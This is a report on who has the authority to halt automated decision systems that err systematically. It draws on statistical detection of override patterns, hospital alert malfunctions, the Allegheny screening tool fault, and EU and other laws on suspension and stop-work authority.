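# Who can suspend an automated decision system when its errors are systematic

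## Can a reviewer who sees single cases tell that the whole system is wrong?

A frontline reviewer, the member of staff who checks, applies or explains the individual outputs of an automated decision system, can seldom tell from her own cases that the whole system is wrong, and when she can, it takes time. She can often see that one output is wrong. She can then override it, meaning she replaces or disregards it while the system keeps running. To tell whether the error is systematic, with one cause that recurs across cases, she would need to see many cases, and other people handle most of them.

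A reviewer may see too little to recognize a systematic error. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that screeners at the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, spend 25 to 35 minutes on a call, which means fewer than twenty calls in an eight-hour day. At that rate, if an office assigns cases at random, a fault that affects one case in twenty-five reaches each reviewer less than once a day on average, and no reviewer sees noticeably more of these errors than another. Reviewers also often never see the cases that the system let through, such as a payment that the software should have flagged. Nor do they know what their colleagues have been doing, so ten people can correct the same mistake in the same week and each think it is an isolated error. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) observe in *Structured override reasons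 for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that other users often cannot see the reasons a clinician gives for dismissing a warning.

### What pooling is worth

A test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised for quality control in manufacturing, the sequential probability ratio test, puts numbers on this. Suppose that reviewers make justified overrides in 2% of cases while the system is sound, and that a fault raises the figure to 6%. After every case the tester adds something to a running score: the logarithm of the probability of what just happened if the system is faulty, divided by its probability if the system is sound. An override adds ln(0.06/0.02), about 1.10. A case without an override adds ln(0.94/0.98), about −0.04. If the fault is real, the average gain per case is

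0.06 ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.027

The tester raises the alarm when the score reaches an upper limit and clears the system when it falls to a lower one. These limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. For a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real fault, the upper limit is ln(0.95/0.001), about 6.86, and the lower limit is ln(0.05/0.999), about −2.99. If there is a real fault, the score ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, so on average it ends near 6.36. Dividing this by the gain per case gives about 240 cases. One reviewer with 25 cases a day needs nearly ten working days to see that many, while forty reviewers who pool their 1,000 daily cases need about a quarter of a day.

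A lone reviewer has trouble telling a faulty system from a sound one. She overrides about one decision every two days when the system is sound and about three every two days when it is faulty. On roughly one in five days with the faulty system, she overrides nothing.

The example relies on favourable assumptions. It assumes that the cases are independent and that the fault affects all desks equally. It also assumes that somebody knows both rates, including the 2%, which can only come from a period when the system was working properly. Reviewers must recognise every error and record every justified override, and overrides made for other reasons must stay out of the count. (Wald's formula also leaves out the small amount by which the score overshoots its limit, which adds at most about 40 cases.) A rise in the rate doesn't identify its cause, so someone still has to investigate. How strong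 the suspicion should be before anyone halts the system depends on the consequences of a halt, and the 0.1% here is only for illustration.

The assumption that reviewers recognise errors is probably the weakest of these. If they notice only half of all errors, the recorded rates drop to 1% and 3%, and the test needs about 480 cases, which would take one person 19 working days and forty reviewers pooling their cases half a day. The test takes longer still if reviewers recognise the familiar errors but miss half of the new ones. The recorded rate then rises only from 2% to 4%, and the test needs about 800 cases, or 32 working days for one person. Both figures assume that the tester has adjusted the expected rates for missed errors. A tester who still compares 2% with 6% when the recorded rate is 3% will see the score drift downwards and will most likely clear a faulty system.

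The date on which a fault began is also usually unknown. This is a problem for Wald's test, because a long run of sound cases before the fault lowers the score, or ends the test with a finding that the system is sound. The cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page of Cambridge published in 1954, solves this by adding each case's contribution to the score and resetting the score to zero whenever it would turn negative. With the same upper limit of 6.86, the chart takes roughly 220 to 240 cases to detect a fault that starts when the score is zero. Because the chart never stops, it will eventually raise a false alarm, so its reliability is expressed as a rate of false alarms instead of a single probability. Here that rate is on average no more than one in 50,000 cases, which for the pooled office means one every ten weeks or longer. Raising the limit to about 9.8 reduces the rate to one in a million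 cases, or some four years of work, and delays detection by only another hundred cases or so.

The statistical analysis takes little work once the cases are collected. In practice, the problem has mostly been that the errors were not visible or that nobody collected the overrides.

### Errors that show and errors that don't

Hospitals offer the best-documented examples because their software logs every alert it displays. Clinical decision support programs remind doctors and nurses to order a test or warn them about a drug. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from alert logs, source code, interviews and, in one case, backup tapes. They estimated the size of each fault by fitting a line to the alert counts outside the faulty period and comparing the count it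 predicted for that period with the actual one.

| Fault | Effect on alerts | How long it ran | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal code for the heart drug amiodarone changed, and the alert rule kept the old code | About 9,800 reminders for thyroid tests missing | November 2009 to February 2013 | A researcher's demonstration of the alert failed |
| Someone added two stray conditions to the rule on lead tests for two-year-olds | About 177,000 reminders missing | 850 days | Researchers plotted the firing rates of all 201 alerts, after the rule had started working again |
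| A software upgrade disturbed the code behind the reminders | About 859,000 surplus reminders | A few days | Many users reported it at once |
| A drug-classification service failed after a server restart | About 70,000 surplus suggestions of antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | Users reported it almost at once |

In four cases from one hospital, clinicians complained immediately when the software produced too many alerts (a healthy two-month-old boy drew a reminder for a mammogram), but faults that produced too few ran for years. The amiodarone fault was especially hard to notice. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued, and the rule applied only after a year of treatment. The fault therefore had no visible effect for the first twelve months, even in the total number of alerts. A doctor treating one patient could not have detected it, because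 a missing reminder could also mean that the patient didn't need one.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians who run such software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had met at least one malfunction. Officers said they had found malfunctions through user reports (24), ongoing testing (9) and reports on the system's performance (6). This is weak evidence that user reports work well, because the sample is small and self-selected and the officers could count only the faults that somebody had found. Eighteen of the 29 had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every fault before it reached a user.

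According to the Boston investigation, end users often knew about the malfunctions, but the software's developers and the hospital's safety leaders mostly did not, and were surprised by how often they occurred. This matters to the question of stopping a system because the evidence on the wards had not reached either group.

Similar faults also occur at different institutions, so a hospital may discover a fault that another hospital has already found. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine such faults from a range of healthcare organisations. Some caused false alerts and others caused missing ones. A common cause was a list of administration routes that included forms of a drug that never reach the bloodstream.

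### What override records can and cannot carry

*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested whether overrides could serve as the missing channel at Partners HealthCare, the Brigham's parent group. The electronic record there let clinicians type a reason when they dismissed an alert. The system stored these comments in a database for audits but sent them to no one in particular. A student researcher reading through overrides noticed by chance that some of the comments were angry.

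The team started with all the interruptive alerts of this type from May 2015 to March 2017. Of the 282 rules that had fired, 120 had drawn at least ten comments each, for a total of 36,369. One reviewer read up to fifty comments per rule and checked them against the patient's chart and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer went over the findings. They set a low bar for classing a rule as broken, requiring only one alert that appeared contrary to the rule's own stated logic, and 62 of the 120 rules met it. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. Together these make up 27% of all the rules that had fired, which is a lower bound because the team did not investigate rules with few comments.

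Some of the comments showed what was wrong with a rule. One rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who weren't taking one, and a clinician had typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!". The software filed carvedilol under a related drug class that the rule did not check. Another rule warned of low potassium in patients on digoxin, a heart drug, but it also fired whenever the laboratory entered a word instead of a number. After this was fixed, the rule's weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

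Aaron and colleagues then tested whether a computer could pick out the malfunctioning rules without the manual reading. They ranked the 120 rules in three ways and measured each ranking by the chance that it put a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule above a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Ranking by how often an alert drew a comment scored 0.487. Ranking by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation scored 0.723, and a simple trained text classifier scored 0.738. Sixteen of the top twenty rules on the irritation list had a malfunction, compared with about twelve expected from a random order. Some of this agreement was built in, because the same comments had guided the manual classification. The frequency result is more instructive for anyone who plans to monitor override counts, because the content of the comments helped identify bad rules but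 their frequency did not. The hospital group dropped the classifier and had a daily email of all new comments sent to the people who maintain the rules, with the irritated ones highlighted.

A sequential test on override logs works only where staff record meaningful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers roughly 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. For 37.7% of them the clinician gave no reason, and for another 43.3% the recorded reason was the menu entry "physician approved override". Fewer than one in 200 had a free-text explanation, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings of letters. Such a log would provide almost no usable data for a sequential test.

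More recent studies point the same way. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) concerns an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it in 742 of 1,243 firings, but 650 of those overrides are no evidence of a fault, because the clinicians meant to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. The 98 free-text comments were more informative, and included outright disagreement with the recommendation and reports of patients who could not tolerate the drug.

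*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The number of alerts was steady for eight of the eleven and had risen sharply for the other three, yet the two groups had almost identical override rates, 95.0% and 95.3%. Staff also overrode about three in four of the remaining alerts. When override rates are already this high, they cannot jump from 2% to 6%, and only the change in the number of alerts over time distinguished the three from the other eight.

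One of the three alerts, for patients whose isolation precautions did not match their infection, surged in April 2023. A panel of more than thirty experts did not recognise the alert, and a technical group found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The team knew from the logs where to look, but had to interview staff at the site to learn why the alert had surged. The hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time. A search for bugs can therefore find nothing while an automated decision system is producing unwanted output in bulk.

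### A wrong score that staff worked around

The Allegheny hotline is the most troubling case because its staff did well. Since August 2016, its screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child will be referred again or placed outside the home. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool computes this score from county records, and the screener then recommends whether to investigate. In the period at issue, a placement score of 18 or more made the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and only a supervisor could approve leaving it uninvestigated.

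The database queries behind the live score wrongly returned zero for some inputs, so past events in a family's record dropped out of the calculation, and the wrong scores were mostly too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score screeners saw with the score the model gives on correct inputs, using decisions up to December 2017. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged referrals to investigation, but only 57% of those that should not have been flagged. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher to investigation, and around 30% of the rest. The investigators' later decisions supported the screeners' choices. In this band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals that reached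 them, and for 15% of the others.

These comparisons are retrospective and based on ordinary work, so other differences between the referrals could explain part of the results. Cheng and Chouldechova later controlled for case characteristics and differences between supervisors, and also found that screeners were more likely to send on a referral with an underestimated score. They found no sign that experienced screeners compensated better than newer ones. Even with better information within reach, staff still followed the wrong flag 57% of the time.

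The screeners could read the family's correct history in the county's own data system, but they could not see the values that had gone into the score. A screener who saw a long history next to a low score could easily assume that the model weighed things differently from a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

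According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted until February 2019, up to two and a half years after the launch. It seems to have outlasted the model it was feeding, since the county replaced the first version of the tool after November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A fault in the queries could well survive a change of model. De-Arteaga and colleagues write only that "it was discovered" some time after deployment, without saying by whom. The screeners were unaware of the fault, so they are very unlikely to have discovered it. In its first months the tool had another defect, which left referrals without a score if the county had no earlier information on the children. Everyone could see that defect, and it was gone by 1 December 2016.

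Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports 61% agreement with the automatic flags between December 2016 and November 2018, so staff rejected about four flags in ten. The county had told them that the flag was a default and not an order, so this rate could have reflected either healthy discretion or a broken tool. A single override was weak evidence that a flag was wrong, because staff overrode 43% of wrong flags and 34% of flags in general. Even if every flag had suddenly become wrong, Wald's test with the earlier error rates would have needed about 365 flagged referrals to tell the two rates apart, and it would have needed more in practice because only some flags were wrong. Disagreements were brought together only when a supervisor had to give special approval, which applied to high scores that staff wanted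 to reject, while the fault mostly made scores too low.

An outside evaluation covering the same months, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compared about 34,000 children referred between December 2016 and May 2018 with about 31,000 referred before the launch. After the launch, a larger share of the children sent to investigation turned out to need further action or came back within sixty days. Accuracy may have fallen slightly for the children whom screeners turned away. The evaluators suggested that a simultaneous change in the rules on home visits was the reason, though scores that were too low would have a similar effect. The evaluation measured the combined performance of the tool and staff, so every correct override improved the result. These overrides protected individual children from the fault but also made it harder to find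 in the outcomes.

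## What does the law say about who may or must stop a system?

A reviewer who concludes that the whole system is wrong needs somebody with the power to halt it, but hardly any law specifies who that is. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which has some of the most detailed rules, obliges an organisation to suspend a high-risk AI system when there is reason to think it presents a risk. The Act does not specify which employee may order the suspension, how much evidence is needed, or when the organisation may switch the system back on. This duty will not apply before December 2027.

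The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a benefits agency buys eligibility software, the seller is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The Act requires the provider to make it possible to halt the system and the deployer to order the halt.

### The stop that the provider builds

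Article 14 covers human oversight. As worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood in July 2026, it requires the provider to deliver a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers do five things "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. Under point (d), they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

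Point (d) describes the override. Point (e) comes closest to suspension, but its wording gives the provider considerable discretion. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" governs all five points, so a provider can argue that a stop is disproportionate for a tool that only makes recommendations. The "or" between intervening and interrupting may permit an intervention short of a stop. A "similar procedure" need not be a control on the reviewer's screen, and a form sent to the IT department might qualify. Point (e) also doesn't specify whether an interruption halts the system for every case or only for the person who pressed the button. The two are the same for a machine with one operator, but in an office with forty reviewers, the second would let the error continue in the other thirty-nine reviewers' cases.

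*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act also leaves "safe state" undefined. An industrial machine is often safe when it stands still, but software that pays benefits may do the most harm when it stops, because nobody gets paid. Someone would have to decide beforehand whether the halted system keeps paying at the last correct rate, hands its cases to staff or holds them, and Article 14 gives no guidance on this.

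The provider could supply some of this detail. Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The instructions for use must describe the measures, and the deployer must follow the instructions. A provider could therefore use them to specify who should be able to halt the system and at what error rate. It has little commercial reason to do so, since making the product easy to halt has drawbacks as well as benefits for the provider.

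Another weakness, according to Perez, is that the duty to make a halt possible can pass to a party less able to carry it out. This matters when an organisation adapts software it has bought, because a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. The original developer must then cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access, mainly so that the new provider can show that the system complies with the Act.

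### The suspension that the deployer must order

Article 26(5), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires a deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may result in a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. It must also suspend its use of the system, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to do so.

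The European Commission's *Article 79* defines risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. It uses the definition in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, but only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under that regulation, a product presents a risk if it could harm protected interests more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. Some errors are therefore tolerable, and the deployer has to judge when there are too many.

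In the earlier example, justified overrides rise from 2% to 6% of cases. The words "reason to consider" and "may" suggest that a deployer need not wait for proof, so a suspicious run of overrides could be enough evidence. The deployer would still have to decide whether errors in 6% of cases are acceptable, because the Act gives no figure. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the party that has to stop the system also decides when to stop it. That party usually has an interest in keeping the system running.

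It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. The duty falls on the organisation, but at the Boston hospital, users often knew about malfunctions that the safety leaders were unaware of. The text leaves open whether a hospital has "reason to consider" something that only its nurses have noticed. A regulator could argue that a deployer with a duty to monitor cannot plead ignorance of reports it never collected. That seems the better view, but it is based more on the rule's purpose than on its wording.

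Another difficulty is that the suspension duty refers to use in accordance with the instructions. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries fed wrong values to the model. If a European deployer's queries did the same, it might not be using the system as instructed, and on a literal reading the suspension duty would not apply. The deployer would still have more general duties, such as ensuring that the input data under its control are relevant and representative, but those do not mention suspension. A court might well reject the literal reading, since it would be odd for a deployer to escape the duty because the fault was its own.

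Article 26(5) has a separate rule for serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The deployer must report them immediately, first to the provider. That rule does not mention suspension, but such an incident will nearly always give the deployer reason to consider that the system presents a risk, so the deployer will have to suspend it as well. Under a special rule, banks and insurers satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so they probably still have a duty to suspend.

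Article 26(5) does not provide for partial suspension. The deployer must suspend "the use of that system", and it is unclear whether an agency complies if it stops issuing new debt notices but keeps using the same software to calculate payments. The article also sets no condition for restarting, though one can infer that use may resume once the reason for concern has gone, because the duty lasts as long as that reason does. The deployer makes this judgment too, and the article does not require anyone else to confirm it.

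Public authorities act later. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can impose restrictions itself. A recall can include disabling a system that deployers are already using. Perez notes that if a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, Article 82 lets the authority demand measures to remove the risk.

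These powers follow an investigation and apply to the product on the market. No authority can operate the stop that Article 14 requires. Perez counts four actors with some power to halt a system: the human overseer, the deployer, the provider and the market surveillance authority. The Act connects them through notifications but does not require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped.

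### Does "authority" already mean the power to stop?

The Act arguably does settle who may stop a system. Article 26(2) obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The necessary authority is presumably whatever oversight requires, and oversight under Article 14 includes interrupting the system. An overseer who has a stop button but no permission to press it would therefore lack that authority. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, which Perez quotes, supports this reading. It envisages that the overseer can decide "if, when and how to intervene" or stop a system that does not perform as intended.

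The text also gives reasons to doubt this. Article 14(5) concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The quoted phrase describes people who accept or reject a single result. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so an office could let its reviewers override outputs but allow only a manager to stop the system. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it creates no duty of its own.

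The most plausible reading lies between these positions. If the provider has supplied a way to stop the system, at least one overseer must have permission to use it, or the measure is pointless. That person need not be the frontline reviewer, because the deployer may have assigned oversight to someone else. In that case, the reviewer is not an overseer in the Act's sense.

Legal scholars have not resolved the point. Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that Melanie Fink's chapter on Article 14, published in May 2026, organises the requirements of effective oversight around three markers, beginning with the authority of the human. This makes authority an important requirement, though authority over single outputs might satisfy it. Fink has also warned against making the human the only safeguard against disaster, which is a reason to look beyond the individual overseer. Lena Enqvist's 2023 article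 on what human oversight means, when it applies and who carries it out appeared before the Act took its final form. Perez cites both Fink and Enqvist among the roughly 130 sources he reviewed. He concludes that research on human oversight examines the roles people play in automated decisions but does not treat the stop itself, with its triggers and its review, as something the law has to design.

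Even an explicit power may go unused. The European Data Protection Supervisor will enforce the AI Act against the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) disclaims any legal interpretation, but it lists as a common misconception the belief that operators have authority to decide. Staff may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. The paper's example is the algorithm that the British exams regulator Ofqual used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

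### Which systems, and from when

The July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed all of these duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III includes systems that decide on public benefits, score people's credit, price life and health insurance or select job applicants.

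Older systems get more time, and some may never come under the high-risk rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the revised Article 111. If a system is already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules start, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A lender could keep using a credit-scoring system from 2026 indefinitely, with no duty to suspend it under Article 26, if its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Benefits software that an agency installs in 2027 may therefore run for about three years before the duty applies.

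Some automated decision systems fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output, so software that only applies rules written by people may not qualify. Many of the hospital reminders in the previous section probably would not qualify. Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes tools for detecting financial fraud. Trading algorithms do not appear in Annex III, but financial regulation has its own rules on kill functions for them.

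European standards and Commission guidelines could add detail, mainly on system design. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission is to issue guidelines, in particular on Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements in those articles. A standard can therefore explain how to build a working stop function, but it is less suited to specifying which employees of a benefits agency may use it. The list of topics for the guidelines is open, so they could also cover the deployer's duties.

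### From a single decision to the whole system

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) comes closer to what a frontline reviewer would need. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Unlike the AI Act, it links findings about individual decisions to consequences for the whole system.

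Under Article 10 in the text on EUR-Lex, a platform must oversee the effects of individual automated decisions and evaluate them at least every two years, involving workers' representatives. If the oversight or evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or shows that decisions have infringed a worker's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate", changing the system or discontinuing its use.

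Under Article 11, a single complaint can have the same result. A worker can ask the platform to review a decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or offer adequate compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take the steps needed to prevent a recurrence, which again can include changing or discontinuing the system. One proven error is therefore enough to require the platform to consider the cause. In the hospitals and at the child-abuse hotline described earlier, staff corrected errors for months or years without anyone being required to do so.

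The aim of avoiding "such decisions in the future" also works as a rough condition for restarting a system. A platform that turns the system back on without fixing the fault has not met that condition.

Under the directive, overseers must have the competence, training and authority their function requires, "including for overriding automated decisions". They must also be protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment when they exercise that function. The only power it names for them is overriding decisions. The platform still decides whether to change or discontinue the system, and the words "if appropriate" give it some latitude. This is a further reason for caution about the AI Act, because EU legislators used almost the same phrase about authority in the directive and named only the power over individual decisions.

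Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If they meet the deadline, the duty to consider discontinuing a faulty system will apply to platforms a year before the AI Act's suspension duty applies to any employer. Data protection authorities will enforce Articles 10 and 11 of the directive on data protection matters, with fines up to the higher of the two ceilings in the EU's general data protection law.

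### Protection for staff who raise the alarm

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no equivalent protection for overseers. The Act relies instead on Article 87, which applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation against workers who report a breach through internal or official channels, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, even if it turns out to be mistaken.

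This protection leaves two gaps for an employee who notices a repeating error. First, it depends on a breach of law, and an inaccurate system does not necessarily breach the AI Act. Until December 2027, a deployer does not even breach Article 26 by continuing to use a high-risk system that presents a risk. A faulty decision may still infringe other EU rules that the whistleblower directive covers, such as those on data protection. Second, the directive protects the employee when she reports a problem, but it gives her no power to halt the system and does not specifically protect her if she halts it without permission. The legal right to leave dangerous work does not help her either, because it covers physical danger to workers, not harm to the people the system makes decisions about.

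### Stopping rules elsewhere

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international declarations, technical standards and the policies of AI companies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, which he defines broadly as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the capacity to halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

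Most of these have little to do with systematic error in decisions about people. China's 2023 measures require providers to stop generating illegal content. California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated material, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU, Vietnam and the older of the two Korean acts provide for stopping a system in operation. The table compares these with the Platform Work Directive, which is not among Perez's forty.

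| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Public power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 26(5) and 79 | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | The deployer suspends its use | Order to correct, withdraw or recall, after an evaluation |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | High risk of discrimination, or a decision that infringed a worker's rights | The platform changes or discontinues the system, if appropriate | Supervision and fines |
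| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | A serious incident | Developers and providers correct, suspend or recall the system | Order to suspend, recall or reassess |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Whoever receives the request, unless there is good cause to refuse | Request for an emergency shutdown |

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibilities more fully than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the authorities can ask for suspension if there is a risk of serious harm, even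 before any incident. But the law divides these responsibilities between companies and the state. As Perez describes it, Article 12 gives no role to the employee who sees the errors first.

Korea's emergency shutdown requires an imminent threat to people's lives or bodies, which few automated decisions about money would pose. A system that wrongly cuts thousands of people's benefits may do great damage without meeting that condition. The head of any central government agency can request a shutdown, but Perez doubts that a power spread so widely, with no dedicated organisation behind it, could work in an emergency.

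None of the forty instruments fully sets out how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Perez's count leaves out laws that regulate an existing activity that now uses AI, so it misses stopping powers in sectoral law. Texas, for example, requires its transport department to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition.

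In the United States, Perez finds no AI-specific instrument that resolves how to stop a running system. State laws mostly impose duties to report, assess or disclose. His survey does not cover the federal government's rules for its own agencies, which do provide for discontinuing a system. In Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. An agency had to stop using a high-impact system that did not comply, although its chief AI officer could waive individual practices. Because this duty depends on whether the safeguards are in place, a compliant system could keep making the same mistake without triggering it.

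Perez also offers some evidence that harmful systems can keep running because nobody has the authority to stop them. He had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In 632 of them, nobody stopped the system although stopping it was possible in principle. In 506 of these, about 80%, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry out or compel a stop. In the other 126, the technology to stop the system was missing. For economic harms, the share without authority was 92%. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts used it for years after researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it.

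The proportions are uncertain because Perez's coding rules classed deepfakes and other fabricated media as legal gaps, which raises the legal share, and because he has no measure of how often the two models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. His figures by type of system are probably the most relevant to benefits, credit and insurance. Among tools that do not act on their own, authority was missing in 467 of 538 cases, compared with 5 of 35 for autonomous systems such as vehicles and robots. With ordinary decision software, then, someone could usually have switched the system off, but no one had the authority to do so or to make others do it.

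## Do workers use the authority to stop dangerous work?

Workers often stop work when doing so is a routine way to ask for help, but apparently seldom when it means declaring an emergency. Industry has decades of experience with stop-work authority, a rule that many employers in dangerous trades use to let any worker halt a task they believe is dangerous without asking permission. This is the closest existing model for a frontline reviewer who wants to halt a decision system. Unlike the stop function in the EU's AI Act, it also specifies who may use it.

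### What the rules grant

One of the most explicit rules covers offshore oil and gas in the United States. The federal regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), introduced it in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). According to the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an operator's procedures must give all personnel the responsibility and authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent danger. An imminent danger is any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

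Each facility has one person with "ultimate work authority", and everyone on board must know at all times who that is. Work may resume only when this person determines that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists", and the operator must document the decision in writing as soon as practicable. The rule doesn't specify what the worker who stopped the job has to believe. The words "does not exist" suggest that the drafters expected some stops to be mistaken, but the rule doesn't explicitly protect a mistaken worker from reprisal.

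The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, has a more detailed rule for its own staff, *Stop Work* (2024). It requires them to stop their own activity if they believe in good faith that it exposes them to imminent danger and they cannot remove the danger immediately. A belief is in good faith if a reasonable person would share it. The line manager must evaluate the concern before the activity restarts. If the manager agrees that the danger is real, the activity needs a new or revised hazard review and must be authorised again. If not, the manager must explain why and direct the staff to resume. Anyone who still disagrees can ask the Chief Safety Officer for an inspection.

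Staff have less power over other people's work. They must warn colleagues whom they see in danger and instruct them to stop, but if the colleagues carry on, staff can only report it. Members of the safety office can order anyone to stop. The Chief Safety Officer then either lifts the order or replaces it with a written one, which must list what the unit has to do before the officer will consider lifting it. The officer lifts a written order once the danger is gone and unlikely to recur. The AI Act's suspension duty has no such condition for restarting. The directive does, however, lack a clause against reprisals. It cites the federal regulation on refusing dangerous work, which protects employees who refuse, but only under narrower conditions, such as having first asked the employer to remove the danger.

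The European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), the framework law on health and safety at work, applies to nearly all employers, public and private. Under Article 8, employers must enable workers to stop work or leave when they face "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger", and workers who leave may not suffer any disadvantage. If a worker cannot reach her superior when she or other people are in serious and imminent danger, she must be able to take appropriate steps herself. She may not suffer any disadvantage for doing so unless she acted carelessly or negligently. Article 13 sets a lower bar for reporting, requiring workers to inform the employer of any situation they have reasonable grounds to consider a serious and immediate danger.

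| Rule | Who may stop | What it takes | Who decides on restarting | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore rule | All personnel | An imminent danger to people or the environment | The holder of ultimate work authority | The operator's procedures must rule out reprisals |
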